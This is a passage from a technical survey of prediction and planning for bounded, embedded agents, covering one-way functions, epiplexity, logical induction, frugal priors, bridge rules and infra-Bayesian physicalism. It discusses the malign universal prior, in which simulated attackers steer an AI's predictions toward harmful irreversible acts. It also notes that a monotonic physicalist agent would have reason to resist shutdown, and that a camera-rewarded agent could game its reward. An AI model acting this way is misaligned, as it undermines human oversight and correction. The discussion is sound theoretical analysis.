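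### Prediction and codebreaking

Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) observed in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* that "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not".

A predictor would do better if cryptography were impossible. If there were no one-way functions, a fast method could usually reverse any fast computation. One such computation treats a random string as a program, runs it on a universal machine for T steps and returns the output. Reversing it means finding a program that could have produced the observed data. The predictor could then keep running that program to get the next bit.

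A predictor should choose among the programs that fit the data with the right odds, because those programs may disagree about the next bit. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) defines such an extrapolator exactly. A machine uses random coin tosses to produce an output. Given the output, the extrapolator returns coin tosses that could have produced it. These tosses, paired with the output, must have almost the same distribution as the real tosses paired with the output. This amounts to sampling a hypothesis from the Bayesian posterior. Impagliazzo and Levin add that the average time for universal prediction is polynomially related to the average time for inverting the hardest one-way function.

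Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, linked both problems to measuring simplicity. They measure a string's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that prints it within a polynomial time limit. One-way functions exist exactly when no fast program can compute this length correctly for nearly all random strings. So if cryptography is possible, Emmy also has no fast and reliable way to tell how simple her data are.

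Impagliazzo and Levin did not fully prove their claim about prediction, but Hirahara and Nanashima worked the idea out in full in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023). ("Pessiland" is Impagliazzo's name for a possible world with hard problems but no cryptography.) Their predictor does well in most of the worlds that a short, fast program generates at random, but it may be very slow in a particular one because its running time grows exponentially with that world's computational depth. Computational depth is roughly the difference in length between the world's shortest fast description and its shortest description of any kind.

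*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) removes this exception by assuming that a fast program can estimate the time-bounded complexity of every string well. No such program exists if one-way functions do. A second result relies on no unproven assumption and comes closer to giving a bounded agent what Solomonoff promised. Hirahara and Nanashima construct a family of polynomial-time predictors, one for each time limit and level of accuracy. If any polynomial-time method can predict a source accurately, some member of the family can too.

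Each member cuts the data into short blocks and predicts the next bit as follows:

1. It draws a program at random, lets it read all the finished blocks, and runs it for a limited time.
2. If the output doesn't begin with the bits of the current block so far, it discards the program and draws another.
3. When a program fits, it uses that program's next bit as its prediction.

Because the blocks are short, it never waits very long for a match. If the current block has ten bits so far, at least about one program in 2^(10 + c) will match, for some constant c, because a program that simply prints ten given bits is only slightly longer than ten bits.

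The family avoids Putnam's argument because each member only has to predict sequences that can be generated within its own time limit. Emmy still has to choose that limit, as with Vovk's method. No member can predict the stretched seed, because no fast method can. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that fast prediction is possible exactly when a fast method can compress the data, block by block, to nearly the shortest average length. Their guarantee covers predicting only one bit at a time, with a fixed level of accuracy.

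### Information for an observer with a time limit

By the usual measures, the million stretched bits contain only about 256 bits of information, which is not what Emmy experiences. Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to an observer's computing time. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data, and draw samples from them, within a time limit T. They then choose the one with the lowest total of

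(length of P) + (expected log loss of P on the data)

For the chosen program, they call the first term the data's epiplexity and the second its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random. Coin tosses and the output of a pseudorandom generator both have almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy.

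Suppose the data are a million bits long and there are three candidate programs:

| Program | Length | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| treats the data as coin tosses | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| describes many regularities | 50,000 | 700,000 | 750,000 |
| simulates the source exactly, very slowly | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

An observer without time for the third program should choose the second, which makes the data's epiplexity 50,000 bits. For an observer with enough time, it's 2,000 bits. The observer with less time therefore has more to learn from the same data, even though the source is simple. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life. Its rules take a few lines, but someone who can't simulate it for long does better by learning which shapes appear, how they move and what happens when they collide.

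The order of the data also affects a bounded predictor's loss. An unbounded predictor loses about 256 bits in total whether the seed comes before or after the million stretched bits. A bounded predictor loses about 256 bits if the seed comes first, because it can then run the generator, but about a million if the seed comes last.

Finzi and colleagues have proved less about epiplexity than these examples might suggest. They show that if one-way functions exist, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a million bits the logarithm is only about 20, and they admit that this is far below the growth they see in some natural data. They got those larger values by training neural networks and measuring how the loss falls. They also warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a network learned will be useful for any particular task.

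So what looks simple depends on the choice of machine, and what looks random depends on how much time the agent has.

### Why planning is harder still

So far Emmy has only had to predict. To act well, she also has to search through possible plans, and that search can be hard even when every hypothesis is simple. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states that if a world may contain traps, finding even an approximately Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard for a few deterministic hypotheses, each with few states.

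Suppose Emmy walks down a corridor with 50 switches. She must set each one up or down as she passes it, and she can never go back. She has 200 equally likely hypotheses about what opens the exit. Under each one, the exit opens as soon as she sets any one of three switches to its specified position, such as switch 4 up, switch 17 down or switch 30 up. If she reaches the end without opening the exit, she is locked in forever.

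Planning is easy under any single hypothesis, because one correct switch is enough. But Emmy wants settings that work under as many hypotheses as possible, and there are 2⁵⁰ plans, about 10¹⁵. Watching what happens on the way doesn't help her choose, because if the exit is still closed, she can rule out only the hypotheses that her settings have already satisfied, and her remaining settings only had to satisfy the others anyway. Deciding whether some plan works under all 200 hypotheses is 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem.

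If Emmy tosses a coin at each switch, she escapes with probability 7/8 whichever hypothesis is true. A theorem of Håstad's implies that guaranteeing noticeably better odds is NP-hard in general, even when a perfect plan exists. This would not matter much without the trap, because she could return to the start and try again, and random settings would get her out within three attempts more than 99% of the time.

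Polynomial-time methods exist for learning to act well in worlds with few states and no traps. But if Emmy thinks about 30 objects that can each be in ten states, her model has 10³⁰ states. She needs hypotheses with some structure that lets her plan without going through the states one by one.

### Uncertainty about logical facts

A bounded agent may know all the premises of an argument and still not know whether the conclusion follows. The rules of probability don't allow for this, because they require a probability of 1 for anything that follows logically from what the agent already accepts. Under these rules, someone who knows the definition of π should be certain of its trillionth digit, but a bounded agent has to treat the digit as uncertain until it has computed it. Theorists call this logical uncertainty.

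The best-known approach is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It sets probabilities for mathematical statements by running a betting market, like the forecaster for partial models. Its central guarantee is that no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The prices converge to consistent probabilities. If no fast method predicts the digits of π better than chance, the market comes to assign each possible digit about 10% before anyone has computed the right one.

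*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists what this guarantee leaves out. It covers beliefs, while an agent needs a guarantee about how well it achieves its goals. It applies in the limit and gives no useful rate of learning. The market also learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, which Kosoy expects to be astronomically inefficient compared with choosing which computations to run. The theory isn't designed for feasible running times, and the market doesn't use what it has learned to improve how it learns. The market has to run longer than the traders it guards against, just as a speed prior takes longer to compute than the sequences it predicts.

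Learning a logical fact can also make an agent turn against its own plans. Suppose a reliable predictor of Emmy's behaviour makes her an offer that depends on the trillionth digit of π. If the digit is odd, he will ask her for $100. If it is even, he will give her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid in the other case. Before she knows the digit, being someone who pays is worth

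½ · 10,000 − ½ · 100 = $4,950

Then she computes the digit and finds it is odd. Paying would now lose her $100 and gain her nothing, so she refuses if she acts on her updated beliefs, as the predictor knew she would. Before computing the digit, she would have wanted to commit to paying. She had a similar problem with the urn, where a naive update made her abandon a good plan.

If a coin toss decided the matter, Emmy could choose a policy using her prior from before the toss and keep to it. Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* explains why this is harder for logical facts. Emmy has to compute her prior, and if she thinks for longer to make it more precise, she may also compute the digit. In logical induction, traders compute such facts internally. Once the market has incorporated a result, there is no reasonable way to find out what probabilities it would have assigned if the computation had come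 out differently.

Benson-Tilsen therefore looks for a "thin" logical prior, one that Emmy could refine by thinking longer without learning more logical facts. The prior would also have to capture what her policies lead to and let her use long computations. These demands are hard to combine because often only a long computation can reveal what a policy leads to. Benson-Tilsen allows the prior to contain some logical facts from the start, since only facts learned later cause the conflict. But a good answer may depend partly on human judgements about what would have happened if mathematics had been different.

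### A prior that an agent could afford

Kosoy's name for what a bounded agent needs is a frugal universal prior. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives it four requirements:

- It gives more weight to hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
- It is rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world.
- For each hypothesis, an agent can find a nearly optimal policy in a time that is polynomial in the length of its history and of the hypothesis's description.
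- If there are no traps, a learning algorithm with a feasible running time has a good regret bound.

Programs for a universal machine meet the first two requirements but fail the others, since a short program can use any amount of time. Kosoy thinks that adding a time limit works badly because the limit is unrelated to how a program's parts fit together. The stretched seed example supports her view. Each hypothesis of the form "this generator with that seed" is short and fast, and the best policy under it is to predict the generator's output. But if one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm can learn which seed is the true one, so a prior that covers all the seeds cannot meet the fourth requirement. A frugal prior must therefore leave out some worlds that run on short, fast programs.

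Kosoy suggests replacing programs with a language whose structure makes large models easy to plan with. One candidate has just two operations, setting non-interacting parts side by side and stacking slow processes on top of fast ones. The best policy can be computed in time polynomial in the length of the description, but nobody had proved regret bounds for the language when she wrote in 2023. A second candidate builds machines from diagrams and lets a designer restrict how much they can express. A third combines logic with infra-Bayesian beliefs, though its meaning is not yet fully defined. Kosoy also finds it plausible that deep learning already uses something like a frugal universal prior. She gives this possibility lower priority, partly because many academics already study it and partly because a breakthrough might make AI systems much more capable.

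Planning around traps remains difficult in all of these languages, so Kosoy proposes metacognitive agents. Such an agent can run any program and observe its output, just as it can act on the world and observe the result. It learns about computations from experience and uses what it learns to plan. This is promising because most thinking is harmless. In the corridor, Emmy can try out settings on paper as often as she likes before she touches a switch. The problem is still NP-hard, so she has no guarantee of finding the best plan, but she can use any pattern that makes her case easier.

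A metacognitive agent can also have a true hypothesis about a world much bigger than itself. For example, it can believe that the world is a sample from Solomonoff's prior. This hypothesis is short to state, and it leaves the agent uncertain only about what various programs do. The agent's beliefs about programs must be partial because no computable hypothesis captures every fact about computation.

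To show how such an agent might learn about programs, Kosoy points to existing methods for identifying an unknown automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. The learner can ask what the machine does with a given input, or propose a complete description and receive a counterexample if it is wrong. The number of questions needed is polynomial in the machine's size. An agent can answer the first kind of question by running a program. For the second kind, it can keep predicting outputs until a mistake gives it a counterexample.

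### Whether an ideal theory can guide a bounded agent

A more basic objection is that no theory of this general type could suit embedded agents. Solomonoff's theory describes an uncomputable way of combining computable predictors, and logical induction describes a slow way of combining fast traders. Both ideals require more computation than the methods they combine. Any agent we can build is one of those methods, so any averaging or preference for simplicity that it has the resources to carry out already happens inside it. The ideal then describes only the extra benefit of a combination that the agent cannot compute. Similarly, a strong chess player may choose the same moves as a committee of all possible players would, without even approximately consulting such a committee.

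Defenders of ideal theories can also appeal to chess. Perfect play means searching every line to the end of the game, which nobody can do. Yet programs that search a few moves ahead and then estimate who is winning play very well, and their designers created them by starting from the ideal and simplifying it. When such a program plays badly, its designers can look for the fault among the simplifications they made.

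This reply explains how an ideal can suggest methods, but not how we can use it to tell which ones are good. Many procedures approach the same ideal as their computing time grows, including some that are useless at any realistic scale. Sterkenburg similarly noted that even Laplace's rule counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's mixture.

The objection is much weaker against a theory whose ideal has roughly the same limits as the agents it is for. A frugal universal prior would have such limits by definition, and Hirahara and Nanashima's family of predictors already comes close, since its members run in polynomial time and compete with other polynomial-time methods. But Hirahara and Nanashima warn that a large constant from the universal machine may make their algorithm too slow to be practical. Emmy has a fixed number of steps before the next observation arrives, and she can't tell from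 a polynomial bound with an unknown constant whether the algorithm would finish in time.

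## Descriptions of the world from the agent's own viewpoint

Even if Emmy had unlimited time, her prior would measure an odd kind of simplicity. The Solomonoff prior and AIXI's prior give weight to programs that output her observations, so a world gets a high weight if its effects on her senses are easy to describe. But the laws of physics don't mention Emmy, and scientists usually call a theory simple if its laws are short.

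To predict an agent's next observation, a program that simulates the whole universe from short laws also needs instructions for finding her in the simulation and for turning the state of the matter there into her inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera. If she acts, the program also needs instructions for feeding her actions back into the simulation. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, call these instructions bridge rules.

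### What it costs to find an observer

Picking out one item from N takes about log₂ N bits. If Emmy could be in any of 10⁸⁰ places, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, her address takes

log₂(10⁸⁰) = 80 · log₂ 10 ≈ 266 bits

Adding a 266-bit address to a program with 1,000 bits of laws makes it 1,266 bits long and lowers its weight by a factor of about 10⁸⁰. For a predictor, the address adds only 266 bits to the bound on total log loss.

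Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, suggests a shorter address that numbers the stars in the order they formed. He estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so the Sun's number takes 75 bits. Picking the Earth from eight planets takes three more bits, and picking one person from seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111. He also guesses that a program for known physics would fill about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest one might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. Even with the shortest program, the address would be less than 1% of the total length.

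To read off Emmy's inputs, the program needs her address, but it must also specify which particles belong to her camera or optic nerve and how their states correspond to pixels. According to *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, these bridge rules are probably longer than the laws of physics. That is compatible with Hutter's 111 bits, because those bits only pick out a person. Nobody has written either program, so both estimates are guesses.

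### Theories that contain everything

Hutter wanted to count these bits because some very simple theories explain too much. Write the whole numbers in binary, one after another:

1 10 11 100 101 110 111 1000 …

A very short program can print a string that contains every finite string of bits, including a complete digital recording of the universe. If program length were the only criterion, this program would be an excellent theory of everything.

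A theory that generates a string by counting through the binary numbers predicts nothing until we know where in the string to look. A million-bit recording appears when the count reaches the number those bits represent. Specifying that number takes about a million bits, so the theory and the location together are about as long as the data.

Hutter therefore splits a theory into two programs. The program q generates a universe, and the program s reads that universe and outputs what one observer sees. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen so far, his rule selects the one with the smallest value of

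length(q) + length(s)

and uses it to predict what comes next. He calls such a pair a complete theory of everything. It is subjective because s describes a particular observer.

The rule gives a sensible result for the history of astronomy. In a model with the Earth at the centre, the planets' positions in the sky come almost directly out of q. In a model with the Sun at the centre, s must calculate where the planets appear from a moving Earth. Suppose the Earth-centred model takes 5,000 bits and its s takes 200, while the Sun-centred model takes 3,000 and its s takes 600. The totals are 5,200 and 3,600 bits, so the rule prefers the Sun-centred model. If a model gets some observations wrong or doesn't cover them, Hutter adds the length of a table of corrections, so the rule also works for theories of only part of the world.

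Hutter's rule also deals with the theory that every computable universe exists. A short program can run all other programs in turn, so q is short for this theory. But s then has to specify which universe is ours by giving that universe's own program. The total is slightly longer than an ordinary theory of our universe. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) considers the lack of predictive power a fatal flaw in multiverse theories and presents Hutter's rule as the solution.

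Hutter's rule largely makes explicit what the Solomonoff prior already does, because q and s together form one program for the observations. But the rule allows s to be any program, so besides extracting what the observer sees, s can add its own exceptions about what happens after a particular observation.

### When a towel covers the camera

Suppose Emmy sees through a camera, and someone is about to throw a towel over it for the first time. The ordinary hypothesis is that the picture will go dark and physics will stay the same. Another hypothesis is that physics will stay the same until every pixel is black and then change forever. This exception is easy to write in terms of her inputs, since the program only has to check whether all the current inputs are 0. If the check and the change add 20 bits to the program, the strange hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the ordinary one's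 weight.

The exception is very complicated to state in terms of physics. A law that depends on one camera has to specify which of 10⁸⁰ places the camera is in, and what it means physically for a pixel to be black. With the address alone, the exception takes 286 bits, which reduces its relative weight to about 10⁻⁸⁶. The strange hypothesis looks much simpler to Emmy because the ordinary hypothesis already contains bridge rules for the camera, and the exception can reuse them without adding any bits.

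*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls this the problem of privilege. Its example is an agent that seriously considers the idea that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, will double if all the camera's pixels are the same colour.

A probability of one in a million matters because there are many possible exceptions, and nothing Emmy sees before the towel falls is evidence against any of them. So she will be far too unsure of what follows any new observation that is easy to describe. A predictor would correct this the first time the towel fell, but an agent with a badly chosen universal machine might keep towels away forever, just as the dogmatic agent never pressed the right button.

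Emmy's prior also takes her existence for granted. A biologist treats the existence of creatures like us as evidence for evolution, because the theory explains it, and then uses the theory to predict that bacteria will become resistant to an overused antibiotic. AIXI doesn't treat its own existence as evidence that a theory should explain. Before it has any data, AIXI also finds being a random clump of dust in space about as plausible as being a robot, because the bridge rules for both are about equally long.

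Solomonoff's predictor needs only a few hundred mistakes to learn a few hundred bits. Kosoy and Appel accept that this is a small burden for an ideal predictor, but point out that the burden is often larger for agents that act. In one standard bound for bandit problems, the time needed for a given level of regret grows with the square of the agent's initial uncertainty in bits, so going from 1,000 bits to 1,266 would lengthen it by 60%. In tasks like guessing a password, each extra bit doubles the time.

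### Agents that the world computes

The mistake may be to start with an agent that receives inputs from a separate world. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) asks what the prediction problem looks like for an agent that the universe computes. He calls this naturalized induction and argues that nobody can yet state the problem properly, let alone solve it.

Solomonoff had to choose a set of environments, a scoring rule and a set of weights, and each of these choices becomes difficult for an embedded agent. Almost no Turing machine contains a copy of a given agent, so testing the agent on all of them would be strange, but nobody has a good definition of what it means for a machine to contain a program. The scoring rule is unclear because an embedded agent could build a new sensor, or rearrange its surroundings to make them easier to predict, and it may or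 may not deserve credit for that. We also don't know how to measure the simplicity of a "possible reality", or even which set of possible realities is sure to include ours.

A time limit excludes worlds that contain Solomonoff's predictor from its own hypotheses, just as it keeps a speed prior out of its own class. If the predictor considers only programs that run for at most a million steps between observations, it needs more than a million steps to run them all. So its list includes no world that contains it, and it assigns zero probability to its own existence.

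Soares's Heating Up game shows that AIXI's framework leaves out the physical effects of an agent's own computation. A box holds ten prizes. An agent can take one prize, or open the box and take all ten by giving a code that takes a lot of computation to find. A thermometer in the box detects heat from the agent's computing, and the box destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. If one agent computes the code and another already has it in memory, both perform the same action after the same observations, yet the first gets nothing and the second gets ten prizes. No environment in AIXI's class can produce this difference, because those environments respond only to the agent's actions.

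Soares has the same complaint about goals. AIXI's rewards are part of its input, so an agent rewarded for seeing smiling faces can earn a lot of reward by putting a photograph in front of its camera. Most people's goals are about the world, not about what they see. But if an agent's goal is to make diamonds, someone has to specify which parts of its model count as carbon atoms, and the model may use physics that the designers don't know.

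Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had already defined an ideal agent without a boundary around it. They first let the world read and rewrite the agent's program and memory, and then they let the world do the agent's computing as well. Write πₜ for everything in the agent's part of the world at step t, program and memory together. The value of a history is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

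Here ρ is the probability that the world will turn the earlier contents into πₜ, u is a score between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the importance of step t. The formula no longer has actions or observations, because the world changes the agent's memory directly. The best agent is the starting program π₁ with the highest value among programs up to some maximum length.

In an example set in Conway's Game of Life, the agent starts as a square of cells, and u is 1 as long as a certain pattern in it, its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, perhaps because it learns to detect and avoid gliders.

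This definition can handle heat, damage and death, which AIXI's framework cannot. However, it assumes so little about the world that ρ has to supply everything. Soares objects that ρ must already contain our beliefs about the environment, so the definition tells us little about how an embedded agent should form beliefs. Orseau and Ring admit that they know far too little about ρ. They suggest a universal distribution biased by whatever relevant knowledge we have, but this leaves open what such a distribution should look like from the agent's own viewpoint. They also show that no agent of this kind can be as good as every other in all environments, because for any agent there is a world that gives it 0 forever and every other agent 1.

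### How a physicalist agent finds itself

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is an attempt to answer that question. Emmy describes the world without mentioning her own position, and a fixed mathematical operation then determines where her program is running, so no hypothesis needs its own bridge rules.

The theory starts with a list of programs whose outputs might matter. A computational universe assigns an output to every program on the list. With ten programs that each output 0 or 1, there are 1,024 computational universes. Only one is correct, but a bounded agent doesn't know which.

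Each of Emmy's hypotheses is a set of probability distributions over pairs of a computational universe and a physical state. Such a set is closely related to an infradistribution, and Emmy judges a policy by its worst case over the set. Because a hypothesis covers computations and physics together, it can express a belief like "the calculator will show whatever 7 × 9 really is".

An operation called the bridge transform then adds a third item to each pair, a set of computational universes compatible with the physical state, meaning that if Emmy replaces the computational universe in the pair with any other member of the set, her hypothesis must still allow that physical state. If a program has the same output in every member of the set, the theory counts that program as running somewhere in the world.

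Suppose that, under some hypothesis, a lamp is on if a certain program outputs 1 and off if it outputs 0. When the lamp is on, an output of 0 would contradict the hypothesis. The program's output can therefore be inferred from the lamp's state, so something must be running the program. If the lamp instead stays on whatever the program outputs, both outputs are consistent with the lamp being on, and perhaps nothing is running the program.

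When chance also affects the lamp, the bridge transform can give an intermediate probability that the program is running. Suppose the lamp has a 90% chance of being on if the program outputs 1 and a 30% chance if it outputs 0. Either way, the lamp has at least a 30% chance of being on and at least a 10% chance of being off. That 40% of the probability doesn't depend on the program, so the bridge transform gives at least a 60% probability that the program is running.

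This wouldn't work if Emmy were already certain that the program outputs 1. Her hypothesis would then rule out every replacement, and the program would count as running in every possible world. The theory therefore needs hypotheses that leave program outputs open, and an ordinary probability distribution can't do that in the required sense.

Emmy finds herself by putting her own program on the list, with a separate entry for each history of observations she might have. If the state of the world determines how her program responds to seeing a red room, then something is running her program on that input, and a copy of her has seen a red room. Emmy must know her own source code to do this, but she doesn't need coordinates.

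When the agent compares policies, it takes responsibility only for actions that follow a history in which the world actually ran its program at each earlier step. Otherwise, it would have to allow for copies of itself created with false memories, and an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn. Kosoy and Appel describe this part of the definition as tentative.

A physicalist Emmy would not worry about the towel, because a law about black pixels has to describe the pixels in physical terms, which takes many bits. She could also count it in evolution's favor that it explains her existence. Her choices make a difference only in worlds where her program runs, so she focuses mostly on hypotheses under which it is likely to run.

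### Why nothing could be worse than nothing

The original bridge transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel wanted this limitation, because a closer look at the world might always reveal some small process that runs the program. But the limitation has a strange effect on what a physicalist agent can want.

Suppose an agent assigns a loss of 10 to worlds that run a certain program and a loss of 0 to worlds that don't. The agent can never rule out that the program is running, and it judges by the worst case, so it counts a loss of 10 either way. Its preference against the program has no effect on its decisions. Only preferences under which running more programs is never worse can affect its decisions. Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the monotonicity principle.

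It follows that no world can be worse than an empty one. For a selfish agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself is never bad, however miserable the copy's life. In the simplest version, only the best-off copy counts. Kosoy and Appel point out that such an agent would have a reason to resist shutdown. They also admit that people's preferences seem to violate the principle, since we can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing.

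They offer four replies, starting with the one they find most plausible:

- Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but people aren't perfect physicalists. Our ancestors had no need to see their own minds as ordinary parts of nature, so human preferences may require a different theory.
- The mathematics is wrong. One could keep only the results in which as few programs as possible are running, but this spoils other properties of the transform, and they expect it to interfere with learning.
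- An agent can never be certain what death is like, because it has never died before. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, death is no longer the worst outcome it can imagine.
- The principle is correct, and we should accept its consequences.

The third reply seems weak because it turns a preference about death into a belief that death isn't really death. A year later, Kosoy commented that every solution she knew still required accepting something philosophically strange.

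*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published in 2025, develops the second reply. Its "conservative" bridge transform allows the conclusion that a program is not running, so an agent can prefer a world without it. The drawback is that learning something can now add a possibility. Suppose there is one physical state and one program with two possible outputs, and Emmy has no idea how they are related. Under the new transform, she confidently concludes that nothing is running the program. If she then learns that the output is 1, she concludes that the program is running, which she had previously ruled out. This is awkward for a theory of learning, but easier to accept than a rule that death is always the worst outcome.

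### Reasoners inside a hypothesis

Bridge rules also create a possible danger for any agent that relies on a universal prior. Paul Christiano, who helped to define reflective oracles, argued that intelligent beings inside simple simulated universes could steer the prior's predictions. People who accept the argument call the universal prior malign. It goes as follows:

1. The Solomonoff prior gives weight to short programs that simulate whole universes with simple laws. It sets no limit on running time, so intelligent life may develop in some of them.
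2. Such a program also needs a rule that reads a stream of bits from some part of its universe. The simplest rules have the most weight. The inhabitants can work out which places these rules pick out, and take control of them.
3. The inhabitants realise that agents in other universes may use a universal prior to make important decisions. They simulate the surroundings of such an agent and write its observations in the place they control.
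4. The program is now a hypothesis about that agent's observations. It predicts perfectly until a critical moment, when the inhabitants write something false that leads the agent to do what they want.

Whether this would work depends on two bit counts. Suppose the honest description of Emmy's observations, with its laws, address and bridge rules, takes H bits. Let B be the number of bits needed to specify the inhabitants' universe and the place where they write, plus an allowance for the chance that they don't control that place.

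The inhabitants also have to pick Emmy out of all the agents they could simulate. Suppose they choose among streams of observations with the same odds as the universal prior, but skip every stream that doesn't belong to an agent worth influencing. If the streams they keep have a share of 2^(−A) of the prior's weight, each of them becomes 2^A times as likely as before. The two hypotheses then take

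honest: H bits

attack: B + H − A bits

so the attack has more weight whenever A is greater than B. If one part in 10⁸⁰ of the prior's weight belongs to agents worth influencing, A is about 266. With B = 200, the attack then starts with about 7 × 10¹⁹ times the weight of the honest hypothesis. With B = 300, the honest hypothesis starts about 17 billion times ahead.

Nobody knows the real values of H and B, and both depend on the choice of universal machine. If the laws of the attackers' universe were as long as Hutter estimates ours to be, B would be above 16,000, so their universe probably has to be much simpler. It is hard to say how simple a universe can be and still produce beings who could carry out such an attack.

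*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the same attack on an AI system and calls it acausal because the attackers never physically interact with their target. In that version, the attackers gain their advantage by making the simulation's bridge rules simpler than the real ones.

Solomonoff's regret bound doesn't prevent the attack. With the attack ahead by 66 bits, a false prediction at the critical moment adds about 66 bits to the mixture's log loss, which is well within the bound of H. The attack hypothesis then loses its weight, but this happens too late if Emmy has already done something irreversible.

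One objection is that the attack takes too long to compute. The variant of the speed prior divides a program's weight by its running time, so if the attackers' program takes 10³⁰ times as many steps as the honest hypothesis, it loses about 100 bits, which more than cancels its 66-bit lead. But the honest hypothesis is also slow, because it simulates an entire universe to produce one agent's observations. The attackers need to simulate only Emmy's surroundings and can take shortcuts, but their program must first simulate the history of their own universe. It therefore isn't clear which program would be faster.

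A bounded Emmy could not run either program. The attackers could influence her only if she worked out what they wanted her to believe, and Kosoy and Appel concede that the target must be able to predict the attackers' motives in some detail. An agent that never thinks about such attackers is probably safe from them, but this protection weakens as an agent gets better at reasoning about which civilisations might exist in other possible universes.

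Attackers in different universes would also want different things, so their false predictions might partly cancel out. That would make the outcome harder for any of them to control, but it wouldn't make Emmy's predictions accurate, because the correct hypothesis gains no weight when the attackers' predictions conflict.

Emmy might not be making a mistake. If her prior gives simulations most of the weight on her observations, then by its standard she should believe that she is in one. Any agent that expects simulations of itself to be common faces similar reasoning, whether or not it uses Solomonoff's prior, which is a good reason not to blame the whole problem on his mathematics. Still, people in an unsimulated world who depended on her decisions could be harmed if she acted on that belief.

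Physicalism is a more direct reply. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* links unreasonable confidence in simulations to the problem of privilege, which a physicalist agent avoids. Without bridge rules, the attackers gain nothing by writing in a place that is easy to describe. The agent's values must not depend on bridge rules either, or the attackers could exploit the rules there. This is one reason Kosoy and Appel define losses over computations.

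But this reply seems to let the attackers keep any advantage they have from simpler laws. Suppose a universe with 300 bits of laws contains beings who simulate Emmy. Her program runs there too, and a physicalist prior that favours simple laws gives that universe more weight than one with 16,000 bits of laws. She could tell the two apart only after the simulation departed from reality. There is also no regret bound yet for physicalist agents, so nobody can say how much she might lose from such a departure.

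## How little general properties say about a particular world

Emmy could try to avoid false beliefs by believing only in generic properties, which all or nearly all the worlds she might live in share. She might assume, for example, that her world follows computable rules or has some pattern. But the safer such a belief is, the less information it gives her about her own world.

### Measuring what a property tells an agent

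If Emmy treats all the worlds as equally likely, the information she gets from learning a property is

information = −log₂(share of worlds that have the property)

An agent who learns that her world has a property shared by half of all worlds gains one bit of information, because this rules out the other half. She gains about 20 bits if only one world in a million has the property, 0.0145 bits if 99% of worlds have it, and nothing if they all do.

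In the toy world of 30 bits, an agent needs 30 bits to know exactly which state the world is in. A law that holds in 99% of the states leaves more than 29.98 bits to find. A hundred independent laws of this kind would supply only 1.45 bits.

The result depends on what counts as a world, as computability shows. Suppose a world is an infinite sequence of bits. We can number all programs, so the computable sequences fit on a single infinite list. A sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero of matching any particular entry, and these zeros add up to zero. Almost every infinite sequence is therefore uncomputable, and by the formula, learning that a sequence is computable gives an unlimited amount of information.

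But Emmy never sees an infinite sequence. Every finite string is the beginning of some computable sequence, because a program can print the string and then print 0s forever, and another can print the same string and then print 1s forever. So computability rules out nothing she could observe, and even after a trillion bits, the next one could be either 0 or 1. All of the predictions of Solomonoff's mixture come from how it divides its weight among the programs.

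Simplicity is different because it does rule out finite strings. If each program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), the weights of all programs add up to at most one, so there are at most 2^(n−20) programs with n − 20 bits or fewer. Each prints one string, and there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Programs can therefore shorten at most 2⁻²⁰ of these strings, or slightly less than one in a million, by 20 bits or more. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser count that also covers languages in which the weights can add up to more than one, and gets slightly less than two in a million.

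Learning that a million-bit record has a 1,000-bit program therefore gives Emmy at least 999,000 bits of information. But up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ records, about 10³⁰¹, could have programs that short. Once she considers only these, simplicity is a generic property and can't help her tell them apart, so she still needs up to 1,000 bits from another source.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved what became known as the no-free-lunch theorems, which seem to rule out general-purpose learning. If all possible problems count equally, every learning method has the same average error on cases it has not seen.

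Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with breakfast. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only what happened on earlier days. There are eight possible histories. A method has to specify a prediction for each of seven situations (one before the first day, two after one day and four after two), so there are 2⁷, or 128, possible methods. Every one of them makes

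- no mistakes in one history,
- one mistake in three histories,
- two mistakes in three histories,
- three mistakes in one history.

The average error is one half for all 128 methods, including the method that always expects the opposite of what happened the day before.

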